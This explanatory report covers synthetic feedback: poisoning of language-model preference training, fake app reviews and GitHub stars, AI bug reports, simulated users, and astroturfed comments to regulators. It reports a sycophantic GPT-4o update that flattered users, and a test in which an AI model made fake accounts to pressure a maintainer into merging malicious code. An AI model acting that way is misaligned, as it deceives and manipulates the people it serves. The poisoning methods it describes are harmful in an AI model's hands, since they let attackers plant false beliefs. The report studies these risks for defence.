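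Adding honest feedback gave little protection in one of the tests. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time when given two answers to choose from. If 1% of ratings were false, they would barely change an average, but they mattered more here because ordinary users were giving feedback on other subjects, so almost all the feedback on the attacker's chosen subject was false.

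The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same after poisoning, so a developer who checked only those scores would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The training method made a big difference. When the researchers used DPO to repeat the experiment on invented animals, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. *LLM Hypnosis* calls these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below the 51% to 65% in the main test. The DPO result suggests that the weakness is not unique to KTO, but it gives little reason to think the attack works equally well on every system.

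### Learning a preference without acting on it

An October 2026 test of DPO also found weak effects, even with a stronger attacker. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) supplied complete preference pairs, so they controlled the text of both answers. In 10% of the pairs, the chosen answer expressed a negative opinion of AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the opinion. They aimed to make a model criticise AI whenever the subject came up, even if nobody asked for its opinion.

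| Model | Negative about AI before | Negative about AI after | Helpfulness score before | Helpfulness score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 1% | 30% | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 7% | 58.2 | 76.5 |

Both models had learned the false preference. They gave the negative answer a higher probability than its partner in fewer than 7% of the poisoned pairs before training and in about 99% afterwards. But when asked new questions about AI, they usually did not write negative answers.

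This may happen because DPO focuses on the difference between two answers. Suppose a model would write a negative answer 1 time in 1,000 and its neutral partner 5 times in 1,000. If training changes these rates to 4 and 3 in 1,000, the negative answer becomes the more likely of the two, but the model still writes neither 993 times in 1,000. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it separately. They also ran each experiment only once, so the gap between 30% and 7% could be partly due to chance.

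When the same researchers trained models to copy poisoned example answers, the attacks succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time. Those experiments used different models and mostly different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Still, it suggests that false example answers may be more dangerous than false choices. Paid workers often write such examples, and Veselovsky and colleagues measured heavy AI use among workers doing a writing task. However, those workers used AI only to save time, not to implant a particular behaviour.

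Helpfulness scores rose after training on the poisoned data, by 18.3 points for the Qwen model. A developer could easily see the increase as a reason to keep the data.

### What separates these tests from a commercial chatbot

In both papers, the researchers attacked small, open models rather than products that people use, and they decided exactly which data went into training. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate. They told major developers about the weakness before publishing.

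A real attacker would first have to get the false clicks into the training data. A company with millions of clicks may train on only a sample of them. If it used a random 1% of its records, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned conversations to expect 200 in the training set. The company might also discard feedback from new accounts, or from conversations that ask for a random choice between two statements. Varying the wording could help an attacker avoid a simple filter, and it did not weaken the attack in the experiments.

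Commercial training also uses more than clicks. OpenAI combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. A false claim could gain a little reward from thumbs-up clicks but lose more for being wrong. Neither group tested such a combination or trained a separate reward model, so their results could overstate or understate the danger to systems built that way.

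The largest unknown is whether a few hundred false clicks would affect a model when they are mixed in with tens of millions of others. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but they tested shares only down to about one in 100. In a larger dataset, honest users would also be more likely to have given feedback on the same subject, especially a well-known one. The attack therefore seems most plausible for obscure subjects, such as a little-used software package, where a few hundred clicks could be most of the feedback the AI developer has.

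### Genuine clicks can mislead too

The clearest case of user feedback harming a commercial model involved no known attack. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw the problem by 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

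The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says these clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

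A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while clicks score the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and clicks have the rest, the honest answer's combined score is 0.7 points higher. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer's is 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can switch from honesty to flattery even though each signal still scores the answers the same way.

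The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, which may also have contributed to the sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the click signal and left the other changes in place, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

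OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop it. The company had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response.

The user test was poor at detecting this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up clicks by flattering people should also earn more of them in a test. Synthetic feedback would cause the same problem if it entered both the training data and the test, because a model trained to give answers that a chatbot rates highly would also score well with raters who consult that chatbot.

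If the clicks behind the GPT-4o update were genuine, removing false ones would not have fixed it, because people had reported what they liked at that moment and some of it was bad for them. OpenAI said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. That requires somebody to judge the answers by a standard other than users' clicks.

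## What is known about synthetic feedback on AI products and safety tools themselves?

Safety tools need a standard other than users' approval even more than chatbots do, because users often can't see when these tools fail. The tools include AI-text detectors, parental controls that limit what a child can see or do on a device, and security scanners that search software for flaws an attacker could use. They also include content filters, which can block harmful web pages, harmful images and dangerous requests to a chatbot. Companion apps, whose chatbots act as a friend or partner, may have safety tools such as age checks and set responses to talk of self-harm.

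### Why honest ratings miss the worst failures

People notice a false alarm when a filter blocks a harmless website or a detector leads a teacher to accuse an innocent student. Missed threats usually go unreported, because a child may not mention a harmful page that the filter let through, and a student whose AI-written essay went undetected has good reason not to tell anyone.

Suppose two filters each check 10,000 web pages, of which 100 are harmful. Filter A misses 10 harmful pages and blocks 100 harmless ones, while filter B misses 50 and blocks 20. If parents notice every wrongly blocked page but learn of only one missed page in ten, they see 101 errors from filter A and 25 from filter B. Their honest ratings would probably favour filter B, even though it lets through five times as many harmful pages.

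The person rating a tool may also want it to fail. A teenager could give a parental control app one star because it blocks what it is meant to block, and heavy users of a companion app may resent its safeguards most. Ratings are better evidence of what users experience directly, such as crashes, slow loading and false alarms.

Even experts can't tell from a clean result whether a security scanner has missed something. On 24 August 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who founded the open-source program curl, wrote that AI scanners from Anthropic and OpenAI were finding no more flaws in it. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE then ran its own scanner and sent him 29 reports, six of which became entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. AISLE has a commercial interest in this comparison, but Stenberg had posted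 the empty results before AISLE's scan. Customers who used only the first two scanners would have had no reason to complain, because they wouldn't have known about the missed flaws.

### Reviews of apps and business software

The most direct evidence of AI-generated reviews for harmful software comes from DoubleVerify, a company that sells fraud detection to advertisers. In August 2024, it told Fortune that it had found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews promoting thousands of malicious apps (Lazzaro, 2024, *Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps*). The apps were in Apple's and Google's stores and on internet-connected televisions. Some app makers generated five-star reviews themselves with tools such as ChatGPT, and others paid gig workers to do it. One app with many AI-generated reviews, My AI Chatbot, was itself an AI product.

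DoubleVerify found more than three times as many apps with AI-powered fake reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023. Part of this rise may come from more searching, since the company's investigations of mobile app fraud had doubled in 2023. In *The Hidden Threat of AI-Powered Fake App Reviews* (2025), DoubleVerify concludes that half of one streaming app's reviews were fake. The suspect reviews shared a writing style, and some capitalised the first letter of every word. They gave five stars even with comments such as "not quite there yet", and the accounts that posted them showed no activity elsewhere. These are plausible signs of a campaign, but DoubleVerify gives no error rates, so nobody can correct the 50% for real reviews mistaken for fakes.

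DoubleVerify also gives no separate figures for parental controls, content filters, AI-text detectors or companion apps, so its research doesn't show how much of their feedback is synthetic. The OECD's *Google Uses AI to Remove 160 Million Fake Reviews* (2026) reports that Google removed 160 million fake reviews from Google Play, but that total doesn't show this either, because it covers every kind of app and doesn't identify who or what wrote the reviews.

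Companies that buy filters or scanners for their staff can consult review sites for business software. In *AI-Generated Reviews Pose Challenges Since Launch of ChatGPT*, Originality.ai analysed 245,000 reviews from three of these sites, Capterra, G2 and TrustRadius, and reported a jump in AI-generated text after ChatGPT appeared. The data are now about three years old. Originality.ai also used the AI-text detector that it sells, so the audit can be no more accurate than that detector, which is one of the tools buyers are trying to judge.

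AI-written text is also no longer a sign of cheating on G2, which now permits AI-assisted and AI-generated reviews if the reviewer passes a check, for example through LinkedIn or the software's vendor (SalesTechStar, *G2 Launches Conversational Software Review Experiences for an AI-First Era*). Such a check can't confirm that the text matches the reviewer's real experience.

TrustRadius (2026) published 53.7% of the reviews people submitted to it in 2025. A site can reject a review for many reasons, so the other 46.3% is not an estimate of how many reviews were synthetic. The number of published reviews may matter more to a buyer. TrustRadius published 18,905 reviews for the year and lists 6,143 products covered, or about three reviews per product. If a product has six reviews averaging 7 out of 10, three more reviews with perfect scores would raise its average to 8.

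Researchers who mine app reviews for evidence about safety face the same problem. Suppose 100 of a companion app's 5,000 reviews describe a harmful conversation. If the developer adds 5,000 generated five-star reviews, the share describing harm falls from 2% to 1%, although the app hasn't changed. A rival could raise the share by inventing complaints. Researchers should therefore state whether they screened for synthetic text, and report the number of complaints as well as their share.

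### Bought stars and inflated downloads

Developers often choose free software by its popularity. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, users can star a project, and its page shows how many stars it has. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two signs of bought stars. One was accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of them starring each project within 30 days.

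The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. About 90% of these projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample, which supports the detection method. Judging by their names, most of the missing projects were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Of the surviving projects that the researchers classified, 17% involved AI, the largest group after spam and phishing. Of the 78 suspected projects that reached GitHub's trending list, 25 were AI projects. The researchers did not count safety tools separately.

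A simple script or a paid stranger can star a project without any text from a language model. Cheap AI text therefore doesn't explain the trade in fake stars, although it could help a seller write a convincing description of a worthless project.

He and colleagues found that bought stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. They are a poor investment for a company that wants lasting users, but the effect lasts long enough for a criminal, since 84% of the suspected projects were active for less than ten days.

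In May 2026, criminals used a fake copy of a safety tool to spread malware. The tool was Privacy Filter, a free model OpenAI had just released that finds and removes personal information in text. The criminals copied its description word for word onto a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and attached a program that steals information from Windows computers. The copy reached the site's trending list before Hugging Face disabled it (The Hacker News, 2026).

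The fake filter showed 244,000 downloads and briefly ranked first (Fadilpašić, *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*). HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered it, suspects that bots inflated the downloads and the page's 667 likes, according to Glitchwire. If so, there were far fewer victims than downloads, but the inflated count may have helped attract them. People looking for a way to protect private data would have seen what looked like a popular tool with a familiar description.

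### How AI bug reports improved

Bug reports are feedback that the recipient can test, and the curl project has unusually good public records of what happened when AI began to write such reports. Curl is a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. For years the project paid a bounty to anyone who found a security flaw in it.

Language models made it easy to try for a bug bounty without finding a vulnerability. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examines one false report. It named a dangerous function that does not exist in curl, described a crash that does not happen, and included made-up output from a debugger, a program developers use to inspect crashes. A maintainer had to check details like these in each false report before rejecting it.

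LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

The reports then got better and more numerous. In April, Stenberg wrote that false reports were no longer a problem (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). About 15% to 16% of reports identified a confirmed security flaw, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the flood. Many of the rest described ordinary bugs. By October, he reported that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*).

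Ending the bounty probably discouraged some people who sent reports only for the money. But it can't explain why reports increased afterward and contained more real bugs. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better AI models are therefore more likely to be the main cause.

Accurate reports created a new problem because the maintainers couldn't dismiss them. In May, curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. About ten arrived each day for several days in October (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, October 24). Since October 26, the project has asked people to post less serious flaws in public instead of reporting them privately. Stenberg explains that this lets more people share the work (2026, *Do minor curl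 vulnerabilities in the open*). It also gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw, so serious flaws are still reported privately.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that curl had asked to join, sent curl reports of 45 supposed security flaws at once. The table shows what the maintainers decided, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026).

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
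|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 correctly identified something that needed fixing, but only five correctly identified a security flaw. In the one that was completely wrong, the scanner proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Anthropic disclosed that the reports were the work of an AI when it sent them, so they show how well a current system reports faults when nobody disguises it as a person.

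### Claims that a stranger can test

A good bug report includes a reproducer, which is a set of steps or a short program that triggers the fault. A curl maintainer can run it to check whether the fault is real, regardless of who or what wrote the report. Readers can't test an opinion such as "this filter makes my family safer" in the same way. Its value depends on whether the writer exists and has used the filter, which synthetic feedback hides.

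Another difference is that duplicate bug reports waste maintainers' time but don't change whether the bug exists, whereas a hundred copies of one favorable opinion can raise a product's average rating.

Stenberg estimates that checking each report takes hours or even days, while a model can now produce the reproducer from a prompt or two. If ten reports arrived in a day and each took two hours, checking them would occupy two and a half people full-time. A report can also look tested when nobody has run the test, as with the false report that included invented debugger output.

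Being able to reproduce a fault doesn't show how much it matters. AI models often mistake a bug for a security flaw, and Stenberg says human reporters do too. AI tools also tend to find faults that no user has run into, for example by combining curl's options in ways nobody would.

Developers of safety tools could ask for reproducible complaints too. Someone who says a filter blocked a harmless question can attach the exact question, the settings and the filter's version, so the developer can try it. If the filter's behaviour varies, the developer can repeat the question 20 times and count the refusals. Reports of missed threats can work the same way, and developers can use them to find failures that they can't see in star ratings.

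However, the number of such complaints would be weak evidence of how often users meet the problem. A model could try millions of harmless questions and submit complaints about the 500 that a filter blocks. All 500 complaints would be true, but they would be a poor reason to loosen the filter if hardly anyone asks those questions.

Invented people can put pressure on decisions that depend on trust as well as testing. In October, the UK AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), described a July test in which an AI model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

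### Simulated users are too easy to please

Many developers test AI agents on simulated users before real customers see them. A language model plays the customer and sometimes also rates the service. These tests can misrepresent how people would respond, even when developers openly label the results as simulated.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups used the same customer service agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for the same 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. A developer who relied on the most favourable simulation would expect the agent to fail 22.2% of the time instead of 36.4%, an estimate about two fifths too low.

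The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all the necessary details at the start, whereas people often left some out. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of messages from people, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. People more often called the agent ridiculous, while simulated customers more often suggested another approach.

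Simulated ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale on how human it seemed and by 18% overall. But it was slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The benchmark's automatic check, which tests only whether the customer database ends up in the expected state, often disagreed with people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

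The human results also have limits. The participants were playing a role, and someone with no real flight to catch may be more patient than a stranded passenger. They also came from Prolific, and if a few of them used a chatbot to play the customer, the true gap would probably be slightly larger than measured.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

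The choice of model for the simulated user can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by nearly nine percentage points when a different version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played the customer. A simulated user's bias towards one product may also go unnoticed. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether four sets of checks could detect simulated users that gave one agent kinder feedback than its rivals. None did, although the bias changed the agents' scores and rankings.

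Zhou and colleagues studied airlines and shops, so their figures don't transfer directly to safety tools. The difference in behaviour between simulated and real users could matter even more for a companion app, because a simulated user who explains everything politely is a poor test of how the app treats someone who is upset and only hints at the reason. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking stays the same.

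## How does machine-written material reach regulators?

Regulators hear from the public mainly through comments on proposed rules and complaints about companies. AI can write both, but they carry different legal weight, so synthetic comments and synthetic complaints do different kinds of damage.

### What comments and complaints can prove

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment on it. The agency must take the comments into account (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). It must consider the relevant arguments and evidence and answer the important ones, but it does not count comments as votes. It may adopt a rule that most commenters oppose if it has good reasons, and one comment that finds an error in its cost estimate can matter more than a million that only object.

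An argument can deserve an answer even if AI wrote it. For example, officials can check a claim that a proposed test for content filters covers only English. A parent's story about a filter that blocked a helpline is much harder to check, and if nobody had that experience, the story gives officials false evidence about the filter as well as a false impression of public support.

Local boards often include elected politicians, who may care how many residents object to a rule. The number of comments can then affect a decision even where it has no legal weight.

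A consumer complaint is an allegation. It can give a regulator reason to question a company or open an investigation, but a penalty normally requires evidence that the complaint is true. Officials can use a sudden rise in complaints to decide where to look, but they can't tell from it how many customers have the problem, because most unhappy customers never complain.

### From copied comments to generated ones

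In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular content, or charging extra for it. After an investigation, the New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that about 18 million of the comments were fake.

Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced around 8.5 million of the net neutrality comments sent to the FCC. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), the companies paid more than $4 million to lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketing. That is roughly 50 cents per comment. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) adds that the lead generators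 used prizes to help produce the comments, and that Congress received half a million fake letters.

Most of the other fakes supported net neutrality. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments. The two sides had similar numbers of fakes, but together the fakes outnumbered the genuine comments by more than four to one, so a simple count was nearly useless for measuring opinion.

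The comments could be produced without a language model. About 96% of them showed signs of search-and-replace, in which a program swaps words in a template. That is higher than the share investigators called fake, partly because real people also sign form letters.

Max Weiss, then an undergraduate at Harvard, tested whether AI could remove that clue. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, he wrote a program that generated 1,001 comments and sent them to Medicaid.gov between 26 and 30 October 2019. The comments were about Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. They used different arguments and styles, and some described invented family experiences.

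Weiss's comments made up 55% of the 1,810 the site received. The site blocked one of the internet addresses he was using but did not detect the others, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020). Survey respondents who tried to tell the generated comments from human ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his so that they would not affect its decision. Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) reports that he ran the program from a laptop in his dorm room and was not an expert coder.

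### The campaign against Southern California's heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed charging fees on new gas heaters and setting sales targets for electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but more than 20,000 emails opposed these rules. In June the board rejected them seven to five.

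*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted in Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California's gas utility.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that district staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent the comments, and three knew nothing about them. Even if these five were typical, the share of people who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 2% to 99% of the 172. The district called the result inconclusive.

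Several messages also came from the same CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the head of the district for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the emails. Chazz Clevinger, who runs CiviClick, told Takemura that the company did not use AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region. If that figure is right, about 4% of them would have had to agree to send a message. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) calls the comments AI-generated, but the Sierra Club supported the rules and its claim remains unproven. Astroturfing means disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

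A letter's style gives little indication of whether AI wrote it. A file of opposition letters from South Coast AQMD (2025) contains a two-sentence complaint about costs, with a space missing, followed by a formal letter that cites the date the district published the rules. AI could have written either letter, even if a real resident sent it.

The emails had some influence on the district, according to *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. But the board was under other pressure too. Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Two members would have had to change their votes to reverse the result, and nobody has shown that the emails persuaded that many.

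### False names, copied letters and help with wording

Takemura describes a similar campaign in North Carolina, where two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written to them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments opposing air-quality rules that were submitted in their names. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a water heater rule there. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the quarter in which the council campaigned on the issue, but the council did not say how it used the money.

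These cases raise separate questions about whether the named person agreed to the message and who chose its words.

| Practice | Did the person agree? | What the message still offers a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a real or invented name without permission | No | Any argument that officials can check for themselves |
| Many people approve the same prepared letter | Yes | One argument, and some evidence of how many people support it |
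| A person uses AI to word their own view or experience | Yes | That person's argument and evidence, if the AI added nothing false |

AI makes it harder to tell form letters from letters people wrote themselves. When 20,000 people send the same letter, officials can see that it is one argument with many signatures. If AI rewrites the letter for each sender, it looks as if 20,000 people each explained their own views. All of them may have agreed to send it, but the rewritten letters make them seem to have thought more about the rule than they did.

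SB 1159, a California bill, specifies that "person" does not include AI systems, automated agents or robots in laws on public participation, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier analysis by the California Legislature describes the worry that anyone could click a button and have AI agents flood an agency with comments and records requests. The office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author, also points to recent email campaigns by public relations firms. But those emails carried people's names, so an agency would still have to find out whether the people had agreed. The Assembly analysis also recognises that AI can be especially valuable to people who find it hard to take part, including those with disabilities.

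The campaigns that have drawn attention in 2026 mostly concern energy projects and environmental rules, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). The same method could be used on other subjects. A technical standard for AI safety tools might be an easier target if it drew few other comments, just as a product is easier to target when it has few reviews.

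### How much of the text in complaints comes from AI?

The best data on complaints come from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies for a response. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, studied 687,241 of these complaints from January 2022 to August 2024. They used the word-frequency method that Liang had helped develop for peer reviews, with complaints from 2021 as examples of human writing. They counted text that a model had written or substantially changed, but not text where it had only corrected spelling or grammar.

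The estimated share of AI-written sentences in the complaints was 1.5% before ChatGPT appeared, which must consist of false positives. It reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later, or about 16% after correcting for the false positives. On test mixtures with a known AI share, the method's error was always below 3.3 percentage points. The researchers consider their estimates a lower bound because the method can miss AI text that a person has edited heavily. The share of complaints that contain at least some AI text could also be higher than the share of sentences.

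The AI share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had university degrees, at 19.9% compared with 17.4% elsewhere. It was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% in other areas. These differences are between places, so they don't prove that less educated people there were the ones using AI.

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) reports a lower figure of 9.8% for March 2024. The researchers used a commercial-style detector that scores each complaint separately, and counted only those scoring at least 99%. They also found that AI use initially rose fastest in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home.

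Many of these complaints probably came from real customers who wanted help with the wording, so neither figure is an estimate of fake complaints. But the public data have no lasting identifier for each customer, so researchers cannot tell whether one person, or a firm working for many customers, filed many of them.

### Do complaints written with AI fare better?

Companies offered relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of the complaints that Shin and colleagues classed as likely AI-written and 39.9% of those they classed as likely human-written. This gap alone doesn't show that AI helped, because people who use AI may differ from those who don't.

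To isolate AI's effect on whether customers got relief, Shin and colleagues used two facts about each customer's postal area that predicted AI use: how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke another language at home. If these facts affect companies' decisions only through AI use, any link between them and relief must come from AI. On this assumption, the researchers estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). They found no significant link between the two facts and relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but can't rule out other changes after 2022.

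The researchers also ran three experiments with 1,010 people who played complaint handlers. ChatGPT had edited real complaints to improve their presentation without changing the facts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation.

| Participants | Edited complaints compared with originals | Average increase in rating |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Clearer, more coherent or more professional | 0.31 |
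| People with experience in finance | The same edits | 0.32 |
| People with experience in finance | Clearer, but about the same length | 0.17 |

In an earlier pilot, complaints that had actually led to compensation scored 0.53 points higher than those that had not. Better presentation alone raised scores by more than half that difference in the first two experiments, and by about a third of it in the third experiment, which held length constant. Longer complaints may have had an advantage, although the third experiment also used different complaints.

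Shin and colleagues describe AI as an "equalizer" because the people who used it seemed slightly less likely than others to get relief without it. They suggest that regulators build writing help into complaint forms and check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. The benefit of using AI might shrink as more people use it, since a polished complaint stands out less when most others are polished. The data don't show how companies have adapted.

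A model that helps with wording can also invent facts. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), researchers told a small OpenAI model to strengthen complaints about banks by adding a sentence or two about a specific error by the bank, the exact cost to the customer and a document that proved it. The model had to keep the writer's style, including any spelling mistakes. A reader could not spot such an addition from the writing, but a bank could ask to see the document.

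### What effort used to show

A long letter once suggested that its writer cared enough to spend an evening on it. Suppose a customer complains only if the expected benefit is greater than the trouble:

p × H > c

Here p is the chance of relief, H is the value of that relief and c is the cost of writing. A complaint shows that H is greater than c/p. If the chance is 40% and writing takes $20 worth of someone's time and effort, they complain only if relief is worth more than $50 to them.

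Someone who struggles with written English might need $100 worth of effort to write the same letter, and would complain only when more than $250 is at stake. A regulator would then hear about the first customer's $60 loss but not the second customer's $200 loss. The effort a person puts into a complaint reflects how easily they write as well as how much the complaint matters to them.

If AI cuts the cost of complaining to $4 for both, each complains about any loss above $10. The regulator then hears from them on equal terms, but a complaint is much weaker evidence of how serious the problem is.

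A regulator also has more to read when people use AI to write complaints. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers with small grievances and 100 with serious ones. Before AI, 5% of the first group and 50% of the second complain, so the regulator receives 100 complaints, 50 of them serious. If AI raises those rates to 40% and 80%, the regulator receives 480 complaints, 80 of them serious. It hears from 30 more people with serious problems, but at 15 minutes per complaint, reading them all takes 120 hours instead of 25.

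Courts may be losing a similar signal, because a judge can no longer assume that a complaint with many legal citations took days to research. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints from people who brought US federal lawsuits without a lawyer. Among those that did not use a standard form, complaints flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others from the same period. On standard forms, the flagged complaints had fewer citations than the others. The number of citations doesn't show whether they are correct.

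For consumer complaints, the benefit to people who write poorly seems to outweigh the loss of this signal. A bank can check most claims against the customer's account, and the signal favoured confident writers. The loss is greater for public comments, because officials have no records to check an opinion against. A letter in someone's own words used to be better evidence of strong feeling than a signature on a petition. Officials who want that evidence now may have to contact the senders, and in Southern California only five of the 172 senders contacted replied.

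## What do the laws on fake reviews forbid, and are they enforced?

The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, which took effect on 21 October 2024, forbids businesses to write, create or sell fake reviews. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) reprints the rule's full text, which does not mention AI, so the ban applies whether a person or a model wrote the review.

The rule also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and it bans reviews by a company's own managers that don't disclose their connection to the company. A company may not pass off a review site it controls as independent, buy fake followers or likes to exaggerate its influence, or use groundless legal threats to get criticism removed. Star ratings count as reviews even without text.

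The FTC proposed a ban on moving reviews from one product to a substantially different one, but later dropped it. This could matter for AI apps, because a developer can replace the model behind an app while the old ratings stay up. The FTC Act's general ban on deception might still cover this.

### What a business has to know

A business that writes or sells fake reviews breaks the rule even if it didn't know they were false, but a business that buys reviews of its own products breaks it only if it knew or should have known they were false. A seller who pays a stranger $40 for 40 five-star reviews would find it hard to argue that the reviews might have come from customers.

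The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, argued that the "should have known" standard could make the rule expensive to follow. Its evidence was limited because only 18 members answered one of its surveys and 19 answered the other. The hearing officer could not establish whether the costs would be minimal, and the FTC kept the standard.

Courts can impose civil penalties only for knowing violations, as the law firm Revision Legal notes. Under the FTC Act, a violation is knowing if the business knew its conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. A warning letter therefore makes a later fine easier to win, because the company can no longer claim it didn't know.

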